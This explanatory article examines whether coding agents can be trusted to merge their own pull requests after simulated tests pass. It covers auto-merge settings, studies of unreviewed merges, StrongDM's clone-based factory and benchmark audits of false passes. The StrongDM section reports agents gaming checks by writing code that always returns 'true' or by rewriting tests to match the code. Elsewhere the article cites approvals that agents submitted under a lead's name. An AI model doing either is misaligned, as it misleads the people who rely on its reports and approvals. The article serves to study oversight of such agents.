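# Can autonomous coding agents be trusted to merge their own pull requests once simulated tests pass?

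## What happens when a coding agent merges its own pull request?

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task in ordinary language and works on source code by itself. It reads files, edits them, runs the program, looks at the result and tries again. Examples include GitHub's Copilot agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Cursor and Devin. Agents work in repositories, where a team keeps its shared code and the history of every change to it, and they submit their work as pull requests, as programmers do. A pull request is a proposed change that stays separate from the shared code until a person or a program merges it. A second programmer customarily reads the change first, but some teams now merge an agent's change without that review if its tests pass.

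### From bug report to users

Suppose a company sells invoicing software, and a British customer complains that an invoice due on 03/04/2026, meaning 3 April, appears as due on 4 March. Someone at the company files an issue, which is a written report in the repository's list of things to fix, and assigns it to an agent.

The agent starts a branch, a separate version of the code that it can change without affecting the main branch, which everyone else builds on. It finds that the function for turning text into dates always reads the month first, and edits it to check the country setting of the customer's account. Then it writes a test that requires the function to return 3 April when given a British account and the text "03/04/2026". It runs this test along with the few thousand already in the repository. These tests are simulated, meaning they run outside production (the machines and data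 that serve real customers) and use stand-ins, such as a dozen invented invoices, a nearly empty database and an imitation of the bank's payment service.

When the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, which shows the changed lines beside the old ones under a short description. Some agents run further checks first. Copilot's agent runs Copilot's own code reviewer on the change and revises it based on the comments. It also scans for vulnerable code and leaked passwords, according to @IT's *「AIが書いたコードはAIにレビューさせる」 GitHub Copilot コーディングエージェントがアップデート* (2026), a report in the Japanese trade press.

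Opening the pull request triggers continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests each proposed change on a fresh machine. CI may run many jobs, and a failed job doesn't necessarily block the merge. Branch protection, the repository's rules about which approvals and checks a merge needs, can block it. A required check is a CI result that must succeed before the platform permits the merge. Chung and Hassan (2026) point out in *Collaborator or Assistant?* that teams often protect the main branch but leave working branches open, and that administrators can bypass the rules unless the rules explicitly apply to them. In this example, the invoicing company's rules require a passing run of the test suite and one approval from an account other than the author's.

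Once both are in place, a person can press the merge button, or GitHub can merge the pull request automatically. GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* describes auto-merge, a setting that anyone with write permission can enable on a pull request that is still waiting for a required review or check. GitHub then merges the request as soon as all required reviews and checks have passed. It disables auto-merge if someone without write permission pushes new code to the branch, but not if an agent with write permission does. Auto-merge is only as strict as the branch protection behind it, so in a repository that requires a passing test check but no approval, it merges the pull request as soon as the tests pass.

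A merge queue catches pull requests that break the program only in combination. Suppose that while the date fix waits, another pull request renames the country setting that the fix reads. Each passes its tests against the existing main branch, but the program breaks when both are merged. A merge queue puts accepted pull requests in line, tests each one on top of the main branch plus whatever is ahead of it, and merges only those that pass. It doesn't catch a date fix that was wrong to begin with unless a test exposes the error.

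An agent can also take its own pull request all the way to the merge. Agent Merge, a feature of GitHub's desktop app for Copilot, watches the CI checks, fixes failing ones, answers reviewers' comments and, if the developer has allowed it to, merges the pull request (Help Net Security, *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents*, 2026).

After the merge, the British customer may still see 4 March, because the new code has yet to be deployed and released. Deployment puts the merged code onto the machines that serve users, and release lets users' requests run the new behaviour. The company might deploy within minutes of every merge, so that merging effectively ships the code. Or it might send the new code a small share of traffic first (a staged rollout), or deploy it behind a feature flag, a runtime switch that keeps the new date logic off until someone turns it on. How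 much harm a bad merge does depends a good deal on which of these the company chooses.

### Who approved it?

An unattended merge is one where no person examined and approved the change. People say agents "merge their own code" in at least three situations, but only two of them involve unattended merges.

If a person approves the date fix and automation then merges it, the merge is attended, whatever account name appears beside it. Pomona, a Bloomberg agent that proposes small code-quality changes, also needs a human to review each pull request before it merges. *Pomona* (2026) followed one team for three months, in which the agent opened 39 pull requests and the team accepted 32. On 25 of those 32, the reviewers left no comment and did nothing beyond the mandatory review. Most of the changes were small and tidy, and the approvals look the same whether the reviewers read every line or skimmed.

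A second agent may approve the pull request instead. GitHub has offered this as a setting since 1 September 2026. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that Copilot's reviewer can submit an approval that counts towards the number that branch protection requires. The feature is in public preview, and an administrator has to turn it on. New commits cancel Copilot's approval just as they would a person's. Administrators can also limit Copilot's approvals to chosen file paths, so our company could let it approve help pages and keep the invoicing code for people. Five days earlier, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review* (2026) that it had extended automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own cloud agent. Together, the two changes appear to let one Copilot system write the date fix and another supply the only approval it needs.

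The agent can also merge without anyone's approval. This happens when the repository requires a passing check but no review, when it requires neither, or when an administrator's account bypasses the rules. The decision to merge then depends entirely on the tests.

These situations call for quite different amounts of trust in the test suite, but GitHub's records often don't show which of them produced a given merge. They show only which account approved the change and which account merged it. If a bot account did the merge, a person may have read the change and enabled auto-merge, a review agent may have approved it, or CI may have merged it automatically once the tests passed. Chung and Hassan capture this difficulty by distinguishing the mechanism of a merge from the decision behind it. A person's account is no better guide, because agents commonly work through their operator's login. Manji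 (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, found that 71 of 263 merges at one London start-up rested only on an approval that an agent had submitted under the technical lead's name.

An update of 6 November 2026, described in GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), lets programs that query the platform identify Copilot's reviews and comments through explicit attribution fields. This improves the records where Copilot reviews under its own identity, but activity under a borrowed login remains as hard to attribute as before. Researchers could resolve some of the remaining cases by reading the protection rules, but Chung and Hassan found that GitHub shows these only to people with administrative access, so an outsider studying thousands of repositories has to do without them.

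### How common are unattended merges?

Published figures range from well under one per cent to 84 per cent, but they measure different things. Three of the main studies use the same dataset, AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests from public GitHub repositories. All three use only its more popular repositories (roughly, those with at least 100 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark), and most of the requests date from the middle of 2025.

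To find out who executed each merge, Chung and Hassan reconstructed the history of 29,585 finished pull requests from five agents. They classed each merging account as human or automated, using GitHub's own label or names such as "bot" or "codex". Automation executed 54 merges, or 0.24% of the merged agent pull requests. In 33 of these, a person had already completed a review, so the bot only carried out the merge. The other 21 had no recorded review stage. They make up 0.07% of all the requests in the sample, and Chung and Hassan treat that figure as an upper bound on merges that an agent actually decided, because a person who enables auto-merge or waives a rule leaves the same record.

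The figure is an upper bound only for merges by bot accounts. If a developer merges an agent's change without reading it, or an agent merges it through the developer's login, the method records a human merge. There could be many such cases. Of the pull requests from OpenAI's tools, which make up about 70% of the sample, 76.5% went from opening to their final outcome with no recorded review stage.

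*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no visible human review on 84% of 33,596 agent pull requests, merged or not. 61.38% had no recorded review at all, and only agents had reviewed about another 23%. Some of these changes may still have been read by a person, because the study couldn't distinguish silent approval from no review. Pull requests written by people lacked visible human review almost as often as those written by agents in the same repositories (69.2% versus 69.9%). Much open-source code is merged without discussion, whoever wrote it. The content of human comments differed more. Nearly 94% of those on people's pull requests were direct review, defined broadly enough to include a bare "thanks", compared with about 66% on agents' pull requests, where roughly a quarter were instructions telling an agent what to do next.

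*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) used much the same data and reached what looks like the opposite result. Raida and Hou sorted 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025 by the people involved. In 78.9% of them, one developer both reviewed the agent's work and committed code to it. Including requests where a lone reviewer changed nothing brings one-person oversight to 88.7%. Raida told Help Net Security, for *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, that a single reviewer remained the rule even in small teams with more than 30 agent pull requests in the period. But the scheme has no category for unattended merges, because every category assumes at least one human reviewer, and the participant count includes people who only merged or closed a request. Duma and colleagues found few human reviews, so many of these reviewers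 presumably left little record beyond a commit or a click to merge or close the request.

The date fix shows how the three results are consistent with each other. A developer asks Codex for the fix, glances at the result, and merges it without writing anything. Chung and Hassan would classify this as a human-approved merge, Duma and colleagues as a pull request without review, and Raida and Hou as a pull request with a human participant. Whether the merge was attended depends on the glance, which none of them can observe.

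*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) gives more direct evidence of the rule that a team applies. It compared performance fixes by agents, nearly all of them Devin, with fixes by people in five repositories. Without third-party approval, 61% of the human requests were merged, mostly by their own authors, against 12% of the agents' requests. With approval, the rates were 96% and 95%. In crewAI, one of the repositories, a contributor approved a developer's deletion of two lines within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later. The same deletion had stalled at the approval stage when it came from a bot account. These maintainers did not let agents merge their own pull requests. However, the sample is small and covers one kind of task, and 12% is still well above 0.24%.

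The trend over time is no easier to establish. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used another collection of public repositories and found that the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near 14% by early 2026, about the level for human authors. Teams may have been careless with agents at first and then applied their usual habits. But Agarwal and colleagues warn that such findings can reverse depending on whether the developer who set the agent to work is counted as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own code, and either choice is defensible. That developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests, while the corresponding figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. The choice matters for the date fix because the developer who wrote the instruction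 may well share the agent's misunderstanding of it.

All of these large counts also predate September 2026, when Copilot's approvals began to count. Agents were already common reviewers by then. In May 2026 they took part in more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, according to GitHub figures reported in @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026). In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *GitHub Universe* that agents start 40% of pull requests. Neither figure measures who decides to merge, and the public studies do not cover private company repositories, where unattended merging may be most common. Bot-executed merges without review were very rare in popular open-source projects in mid-2025, but nobody has a good figure for the present.

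Whether such a merge is justified does not depend on how many teams already do it. Suppose an agent has written the date fix, every required check has passed on simulated tests, and no person will read the change before it is merged into the main branch. How likely is the change to still be wrong? How much harm can it do before someone notices and reverts it? What must a team add to the tests before it can reasonably accept the remaining risk?

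## What does passing a simulated test suite establish?

A test runs code on a chosen input, in a chosen setting, and compares the output with an expected one. In the invoicing company's new test, the input is "03/04/2026" with a British account, and the expected output is 3 April. A pass of the whole suite means that the outputs matched in a few thousand such comparisons. To conclude that the change is right, the company also has to assume that the code works on untested inputs as it does on tested ones, that it works in production as it does in the test setting, and that the expected outputs are the ones customers want. That last assumption concerns the test oracle, which is the standard for judging whether an output is correct. Here the agent wrote the oracle itself, as a line of code containing the date 3 April.

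Even thorough test suites leave a lot untested. Felsing reports in *Finding Bugs using LLMs* that language models helped the database company Materialize find hundreds of bugs that its extensive suites had missed. The company's test frameworks were still essential, because it could confirm a suspected bug only by reproducing it in a test. Felsing doesn't expect this kind of search to find every serious bug either, since code and documentation rarely cover all the ways customers use a complex system.

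### How much of the setting is real?

Of all simulated tests, unit tests take the fewest resources. A unit test runs one real function but replaces whatever that function calls with stubs, which are a few lines of code that return a fixed answer. The date fix gets the customer's country from the company's accounts service, so its unit test uses a stub that returns "GB". If the real service returns "UK", or returns nothing for accounts opened before 2015, the fix fails in production even though the unit test passes. An agent that writes both the fix and the stub is likely to make the same mistake in both.

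An integration test would catch the "UK" mistake. It runs several of the company's real components together, here the invoicing code, the accounts service and a database, in a sandbox disconnected from production. But the data and the load are still invented. If the sandbox holds a dozen newly created accounts, they all have a country, so the test misses the problem with the older accounts. Other companies' services are also simulated, with either stubs or a test version from the vendor, and a bank's test version might accept payments that the live service would refuse.

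A behavioural clone is a program that imitates an outside service closely enough for other software to use it in the service's place. Unlike a simple stub, it keeps track of earlier actions. If the invoicing program cancels a payment in a clone of the bank's service, a later query shows the payment as cancelled. The company can therefore run its whole product against the clone, through long sequences of actions. The clone will be wrong wherever the bank's documentation was wrong or its builders misread it, and it goes out of date whenever the bank changes the service.

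Some bugs depend on timing, such as when a server crashes after saving an invoice but before emailing it, or when two requests arrive in an unlucky order. Deterministic simulation runs the company's real code on a simulated clock, network and disk, and uses random numbers to decide when messages arrive late and machines fail. The same starting number, or seed, produces the same sequence of events, so a programmer can replay a failure exactly. The simulator can also run through a year of month-ends in minutes. But it only produces the kinds of failure that somebody built into it. If real disks occasionally report that they have saved data when they haven't, and the simulated disks never do, no seed will expose the resulting bugs. Beckett, a production engineer at the cloud company Crusoe, made this objection in passing, saying that a high-fidelity simulator's "process model becomes a problem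 in its own right".

Replaying recorded traffic tests the code on real inputs. The company records the requests that customers sent last week, runs them through the old and new versions of the code, and compares the outputs. Accounts without a country then appear about as often as they do in production. But the replies from outside services are also recordings, so if the new code sends the bank a request that the old code never sent, the recording holds no reply. The old version's outputs are a good oracle for a change that shouldn't alter anything visible, but the date fix is supposed to alter due dates. A replay might show several thousand British invoices with new dates, and someone would still have to decide which are corrections and which are new bugs.

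The order from stubs to recorded traffic is only roughly one of increasing fidelity. Recorded requests are more realistic than invented ones, but a clone can respond to behaviour that no recording contains. A team that wants realistic requests and responses to new behaviour needs to test with both recorded traffic and a clone.

### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM, whose software controls employees' access to other systems, built its development process around clones and dropped human code review. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, describes starting a team of three in July 2025 with a charter that told them to keep their hands off the code. He thought an October 2024 revision of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 had made the experiment feasible. He writes that earlier models accumulated errors over a long stretch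 of work until the program collapsed, whereas the new one began to accumulate correct work.

StrongDM's team had rules against people writing or reviewing code. People instead specify what the software should do and correct the system that produces it. McCarthy's spending guideline is that a team that spends less than $1,000 per engineer per day on model usage has room to improve its software factory.

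The agents made little progress until McCarthy's team added tests, and then the agents began to take shortcuts. A function that returns "true" whatever its input will pass a narrow test that expects "true". An agent can also rewrite a test stored beside the code to match whatever the code does. McCarthy found that adding more kinds of test was not enough, and the team changed what it measured.

StrongDM's team replaced tests with what it calls scenarios. A scenario is a story about a user trying to get something done, from beginning to end, and a language model judges whether the software served that user. The team often stores scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them. McCarthy compares them to the holdout set in machine learning, the data that developers keep out of training to check whether a model has learned something general. Much of StrongDM's new software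 contains AI agents and may behave differently from one run to the next, so the team also replaced the simple pass or fail with "satisfaction", the fraction of observed runs across all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.

The same satisfaction score can result from very different patterns of failure. Suppose a team runs 200 scenarios ten times each and the judge accepts 1,940 of the 2,000 runs, for a score of 97%. Many scenarios could be failing occasionally, or six could be failing every time. If one of those six tests whether a dismissed employee can open the payroll folder, 97% is not nearly good enough. McCarthy doesn't give a threshold for accepting a change.

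The scenarios run against clones of Okta (which handles company logins), Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets, which the team collectively calls its Digital Twin Universe. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* explains that the builders start from each service's published interface and the odd cases they have observed, then compare the clone with the live service until they stop finding differences. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, visited the team in October 2025. As he understood it, the team gave a coding agent the full public documentation of a service and had it build an imitation as a single self-contained program (Willison, 2026, *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*). Jay Taylor, who created the clones, later explained that he aimed for full compatibility with the services' popular client libraries, the packages programmers ordinarily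 use to communicate with Slack or Okta. Compatibility with these libraries is a good check on the form of a clone's replies, but presumably a weaker one on anything the libraries don't exercise, such as how long a change of permissions takes to come into effect.

The clones let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour without paying usage charges or triggering the real services' rate limits or abuse detection. The team can also test failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live service. A screenshot that Willison reproduces shows simulated employees, each with an Okta identity, introducing themselves in the Slack clone; they will soon need access to other simulated systems. McCarthy argues that such clones were always possible but too expensive to justify until agents made the code cheap.

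### Who checks the checkers?

Willison was impressed, but he was surprised to find a security company doing this. He asks how anyone can prove that software works when coding agents write both the program and its tests. He likes the held-out scenarios, which remind him of hiring an outside team to attack a product before its release. He also says he would find the method far less interesting if it cost $1,000 a day per engineer, or about $20,000 a month.

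Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* takes the first doubt further. It argues that testing is useful because a second person brings different assumptions from the person who wrote the program. When the same kind of model writes the code and judges the result, that difference shrinks, and both may miss the same problems. A participant in *Building Attractor*, a Hacker News discussion of the project, gives an example. Suppose a feature must be closed to users in a certain country, and the coding agent reads the country from a label that users' own software attaches to each request. A testing agent sends requests with various labels, sees the right ones refused, and reports success, even though anyone can get in by changing the label. Another participant replied, also without measurements, that a competent testing agent would notice this, and that trying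 out the running product is a much better check than having a second model read the code.

The Stanford article goes too far when it states that no human wrote the test that validated the code. StrongDM's blog explains that people define the scenarios the system has to handle, so some human assumptions enter the process independently of the coding agent. It is unclear how many, because McCarthy's account also shows a tool for curating "synthetic" scenarios, which suggests that models draft some of them. The objection is stronger against the clones and the judge, because agents build the clones and a model decides which runs would have satisfied a user. Some evidence suggests that misleading cues can affect such judgements. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviewers, found that comments in the code and the behaviour specified in test cases could misdirect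 them. It concluded that these agents weren't ready for a factory without people.

The article also raises the question of who would be responsible if StrongDM's software let the wrong person in. Existing legal frameworks are based on the assumption that somebody looked at the work. A customer who learns the product exceeded its satisfaction threshold can't do much with that information, because no industry standard defines a sufficient score and no audit method covers software that agents tested against replicas.

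StrongDM's published accounts contain no satisfaction scores, defect counts or incident rates for the unreviewed code, which would be better evidence than any of these arguments. Willison saw working demonstrations, but they don't show how often the software later failed. The team released one sizeable program, a store for agents' conversation histories with about 32,000 lines of code. An anonymous programmer in *Building Attractor* read a few files for a few minutes and found several likely bugs, including places where the program silently ignored errors. Someone who appears to be from StrongDM replied, welcoming the comments, saying that the code hadn't yet had its full share of correction, and conceding that human experts could still generally beat the models. One outsider's brief reading is thin evidence, but code review would normally have provided an outside reading before the merge.

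Delinea, another security company, completed its purchase of StrongDM on 5 March 2026, according to Ordman's *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (2026). The purchase is little evidence of the factory's reliability. Someone who appears to work for StrongDM wrote in a separate comment in *Building Attractor* that the company had been in a definitive agreement since the month before McCarthy published his account.

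Other companies automate nearly as much but still have a person approve the merge. Abnormal's *How we turn raw Customer Bug Reports into merged PRs* follows one bug report through the security company's automated process. In under eight minutes, an agent changed two files in a sandbox and added seven tests, all of which passed. Two engineers then approved the change without editing it. Abnormal also instructs its agent to list whatever it could not verify, which a passing CI run does not do. For the date fix, an entry reading "not tested on accounts without a country" would have been more useful than many more passing tests.

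### How much should a pass raise confidence?

A pass is evidence that a change is correct, but the evidence is weaker if defective changes often pass too. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 changes, of which 700 are correct. Correct changes pass the suite 98% of the time and fail the other 2% because some tests are unreliable. Defective changes pass 40% of the time. All three numbers are illustrative, and a real team would have to estimate its own.

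Of the 700 correct changes, 686 pass. Of the 300 defective ones, 120 pass, and these are false passes: defective changes that satisfy every required check. The company therefore sees 806 passing changes, and 686 of them, or 85%, are correct. This is Bayes' theorem in whole numbers:

P(correct | pass) = (0.70 × 0.98) / (0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.40) ≈ 0.85

The tests raise confidence that a change is correct from 70% to 85%, a useful gain, but about one merge in seven would still be defective. Better tests or a better agent would reduce that share. If only 10% of defective changes passed, 96% of the passing changes would be correct. The company would get almost the same result by keeping its current tests and using an agent that was right 90% of the time.

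The calculation assumes that the agent submits each change once, but when a test fails, agents edit the code and run the suite again. Suppose that the 300 defective changes come from tasks that the agent can never solve, and that each new wrong attempt has an independent 40% chance of passing. If the agent can make up to five attempts at each task, the chance that all five fail is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8%. In the other 92% or so of these tasks, a defective change passes the suite.

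| Attempts allowed | Correct changes that pass | Defective changes that pass | Share of passing changes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 686 | 120 | 85% |
| 2 | 700 | 192 | 78% |
| 3 | 700 | 235 | 75% |
| 5 | 700 | 277 | 72% |
| 10 | 700 | 298 | 70% |

After ten attempts, the company's confidence is back at 70%, where it was before running any tests. Yet its statistics keep looking better, because nearly every task now ends with a passing suite.

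This is a pessimistic model. If the agent keeps making the same mistake and the suite keeps catching it, retries do little harm and the share stays near 85%. The share also stays at 85% if no task is beyond the agent and every attempt has the same 70% chance of being right. It could even rise if failed tests show the agent what it got wrong, which is the reason for allowing retries. Retries lower the share when the agent can't do a task correctly but eventually produces code that passes the tests. A company can't tell from a final pass whether this happened, though a record of the number of attempts would give it a hint.

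Held-out scenarios help, provided the agent gets only one try at them. Suppose the company takes the changes that passed within five attempts and runs each one once against a second, hidden suite. If this suite has the same error rates as the first, and its errors are independent of the first suite's, 86% of the changes that pass both suites are correct, up from 72% after the first suite alone. But if a failure sends the agent back to try again, the hidden suite gradually loses its value as the visible one did, even though the agent never reads it. McCarthy describes agents that keep iterating until their work converges, partly guided by scenarios. He doesn't say whether the team keeps a separate set of scenarios for a single final check.

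### What do thousands of clean runs rule out?

Bayes' theorem concerns the chance that a change contains a defect, but a company may care more about how often the new code will fail, since a defect that affects one request in a billion hardly matters for most software. Suppose the code fails on a fraction p of requests, and the company tests it on n requests drawn independently. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below 5% if p is larger than about 3/n. So after n tests without a failure, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

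After 3,000 clean runs, which StrongDM's clones could deliver in about an hour, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. A service that handles a million requests a day could therefore still fail 1,000 times a day without contradicting the test result. The true number might be zero, but 3,000 runs can't establish that. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, the company needs three million clean runs, which would take about six weeks at 3,000 an hour. An agent may merge dozens of changes in that time, and strictly speaking each one creates a new program for which the count starts again.

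The bound also holds only if the test inputs are drawn from the same distribution as production requests. Suppose one request in 200 concerns an old account with no country, and the date fix fails on every such request. A random sample of 3,000 real requests would contain about 15 of them, and the chance of missing them all is roughly three in ten million. If the test accounts are invented and all have a country, the code can pass three million times and still fail 5,000 times a day in production. Running 30 scenarios a hundred times each is also not equivalent to 3,000 independent draws. It may show that the code handles those 30 scenarios reliably, but it gives little information about other scenarios.

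Recorded traffic comes closest to meeting the condition, although a week recorded in June would not include year-end accounts. The bound also depends on how many failures the judge misses. If it misses 40% of them, 3,000 accepted runs support a bound of about 0.17% rather than 0.1%. If it always misses one kind of failure, they support no bound on that kind. For access-control software like StrongDM's, even a perfect sample of ordinary traffic would leave out the most important inputs, because an attacker doesn't choose requests at random and will deliberately send the one in a billion that grants access.

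## How often is a pull request that passes its tests still unfit to merge?

The most direct evidence comes from a March 2026 study by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR asked open-source maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, whether they would merge agents' changes that had already passed their tests. It concluded that the maintainers would reject roughly half, even after allowing for how often they rejected code written by people.

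The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent gets the text of an issue that a developer once fixed and the code from before that fix, and writes its own fix. A program then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some of these tests failed before the developer's fix and passed after it, and the rest passed both times. If every test passes, the task counts as solved. This is close to a merge rule that requires only a passing test suite, although in a real repository the agent can usually read the tests and often writes some of them.

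### What did the maintainers turn down?

METR recruited four maintainers: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (which builds documentation) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 agent pull requests from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main analysis covered the 265 pull requests that had passed the benchmark's tests. METR used the other 31, which had failed, to check whether good work was failing the tests. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

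The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and said they would merge only 68% of them, though the projects had merged them all at the time. So a good deal of rejection reflects one reviewer's taste or changing standards. METR corrected for this by dividing the agents' merge rates by 0.68. The corrected merge rate was 24 percentage points below the agents' test pass rate, compared with 35 points below without the correction.

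The two gaps together imply that, averaged over the five models, the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and wrote changes the maintainers would merge on about 23%. The maintainers would therefore have merged about 40 of every 100 passing changes, compared with 68 of every 100 human ones. Measured against that human baseline, roughly 40% of the passing changes were unfit, which METR describes as about half. This estimate is uncertain because the baseline comes from only 47 human fixes. The true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the unfit share between about 28% and 51%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

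Not all of these changes were defective. The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection: the change failed at its core function, broke other code, or had poor code quality. Only the first two are defects. The invoicing company's date fix could have been rejected for any of the three. If it still printed 4 March on some British invoices, it would fail at its core function. If the invoices were right but the payment reminders crashed, it would break other code. If everything worked but the agent had pasted in forty lines that already existed elsewhere, the complaint would be about code quality.

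METR charts these reasons for each model but gives no overall split. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing changes that failed at their core function. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks that had failed the tests now failed only on quality, and Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. Because some rejections were only about quality, the 40% overstates the defects that the maintainers noticed. It may still understate the defects that existed, since the maintainers reviewed without working CI and could have missed some. A rejection is even weaker evidence of a defect in live repositories, where *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that the most common reason for rejecting agents' fixes was that they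 were no longer relevant.

Maintainers' fussiness over finishing touches doesn't explain the whole gap either. METR asked them how close each change was to being mergeable, and counted anything more than 80% of the way there as a success. The agents still scored only about half as high as they had on the tests.

METR cautions that the agents had one attempt, with no chance to respond to a reviewer, and that better instructions might have solved many of the quality problems. Human contributors normally revise their work after comments. The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and the issues were old and small (the human fixes averaged about 17 changed lines). But a single attempt is fairly realistic for unattended merging, where nobody sends a change back once the tests pass.

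### Is it still true of newer models?

One contributor to *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that the newest model METR tested came just before a jump in quality that most users noticed with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR's data can't settle this. Maintainers' merge rates rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only models that had been the best at their release. The study doesn't appear to have been repeated with models from the second half of 2026.

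The closest measure of this is a benchmark from Cognition, the company that sells Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks for which maintainers of 36 open-source projects specified what a change must do before they would merge it. Some criteria are tests, and a language model judges others. A change that misses any essential criterion scores zero. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 51.8% over all the tasks and 13.4% on the hardest fifty.

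These scores can't be compared with METR's 40% because they don't separate changes that passed the tests from changes that failed them. They do suggest that a strong model from mid-2026 often fell short of maintainers' standards on hard tasks. The maintainers chose and built the tasks, but some caution is warranted because Cognition's researchers took part in the final review of each one, and the company keeps the tasks private and sells a competing agent. Its worked example also shows how broad "unfit to merge" can be. The task was to send every warning through a new logging function. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error output. Users would see the same text, but the change missed an essential criterion because the lines could end up in different places if someone later altered the function.

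### How many accepted changes were wrong?

Several teams have counted defects rather than rejections by writing stronger tests for SWE-bench and running them on changes that had passed the original tests. The early results seemed fairly reassuring. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes a manual analysis of 251 patches (sets of edits) from an agent running GPT-4, which found that 12.75% were wrong but had passed. A later study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified found that 7.8% of passing patches were wrong.

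In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests, then ran them on both the agent's fix and the developer's. Two of the researchers investigated any differences in behaviour. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The original test removed values from both inputs at once, and an agent's fix that passed it crashed when only one input had a gap. The team found 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had marked as passing, some of them because its software had parsed the test logs incorrectly. On the 26 Verified tasks that the team singled out for inadequate tests, 15.7% of accepted patches were wrong, so this isn't a rate for the benchmark as a whole.

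In *SWE-ABS*, a second project with the same lead author, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked more deliberately for weaknesses in the tests. They first had GPT-5 write tests for parts of the changed code that the existing tests never ran. They then had it write plausible but wrong fixes, and used the ones that passed to design tests that would catch them. One task concerned how the web framework Django hands a password to a database program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so it passed 25 agent patches that didn't convert other kinds of value to text. The defect is real, but it would affect only someone whose password is stored as a number.

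The new tests can be wrong as well. When the team inspected all 500 tasks by hand, it found 53 whose new tests insisted on incidental details of the developer's fix, and corrected them. The results for the same 11,041 accepted patches, from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025, depend heavily on which tests one uses:

| Extra tests | Accepted patches that then failed | Share |
|---|---|---|
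| UTBoost | 105 | 1.0% |
| SWE-ABS, leaving out the 53 tasks | 1,683 | 15.2% |
| SWE-ABS, with those tasks corrected | 2,184 | 19.8% |

The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The team reviewed 100 of the rejected patches and judged that 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others. The tests for harder tasks were no better. On a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark in several programming languages, scores fell by an average of 16 points.

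*SWE-Proof* (2026) used a stricter standard and a newer model. It checked changes against formal specifications, which are mathematical statements of what the code must do on every permitted input, and searched for inputs that violated them. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 61.2% of 242 SWE-bench Pro tasks according to the tests, but only 17.4% of the 242 according to this check. Many of these failures might never matter in production, because a formal specification covers inputs that users may never send, but they still show that passing the tests fell far short of establishing correctness.

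For ordinary purposes, the SWE-ABS range of 15 to 20% is probably the most useful estimate of the share of accepted changes that are wrong. It applies to agents from 2025 working on popular Python projects with tests they couldn't see. If an agent writes its own test for the new behaviour, as it did for the date fix, the share could easily be higher.

### What about correct changes that fail?

OpenAI's two audits in 2026 mostly found the opposite error, tests that reject correct work. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, mainly of this kind. For one issue, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses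 a different name fails. OpenAI also found that leading models could recite some of the developers' original fixes, presumably from their training data. This could have helped METR's agents too, in which case METR's result would, if anything, overstate their ability.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, audited that as well, and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix were the main problem in only 4.1% of tasks according to OpenAI's agent-assisted review, or 9.4% according to human engineers.

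These low figures are consistent with the re-grading. The first audit looked only at tasks that a model often failed, so it could miss tasks where faulty patches passed. The second counted tasks whose main problem was weak tests, while the SWE-ABS team counted every task on which at least one accepted patch failed its new tests, and found 251 of 500. A benchmark can underrate an agent and still accept some of its faulty patches.

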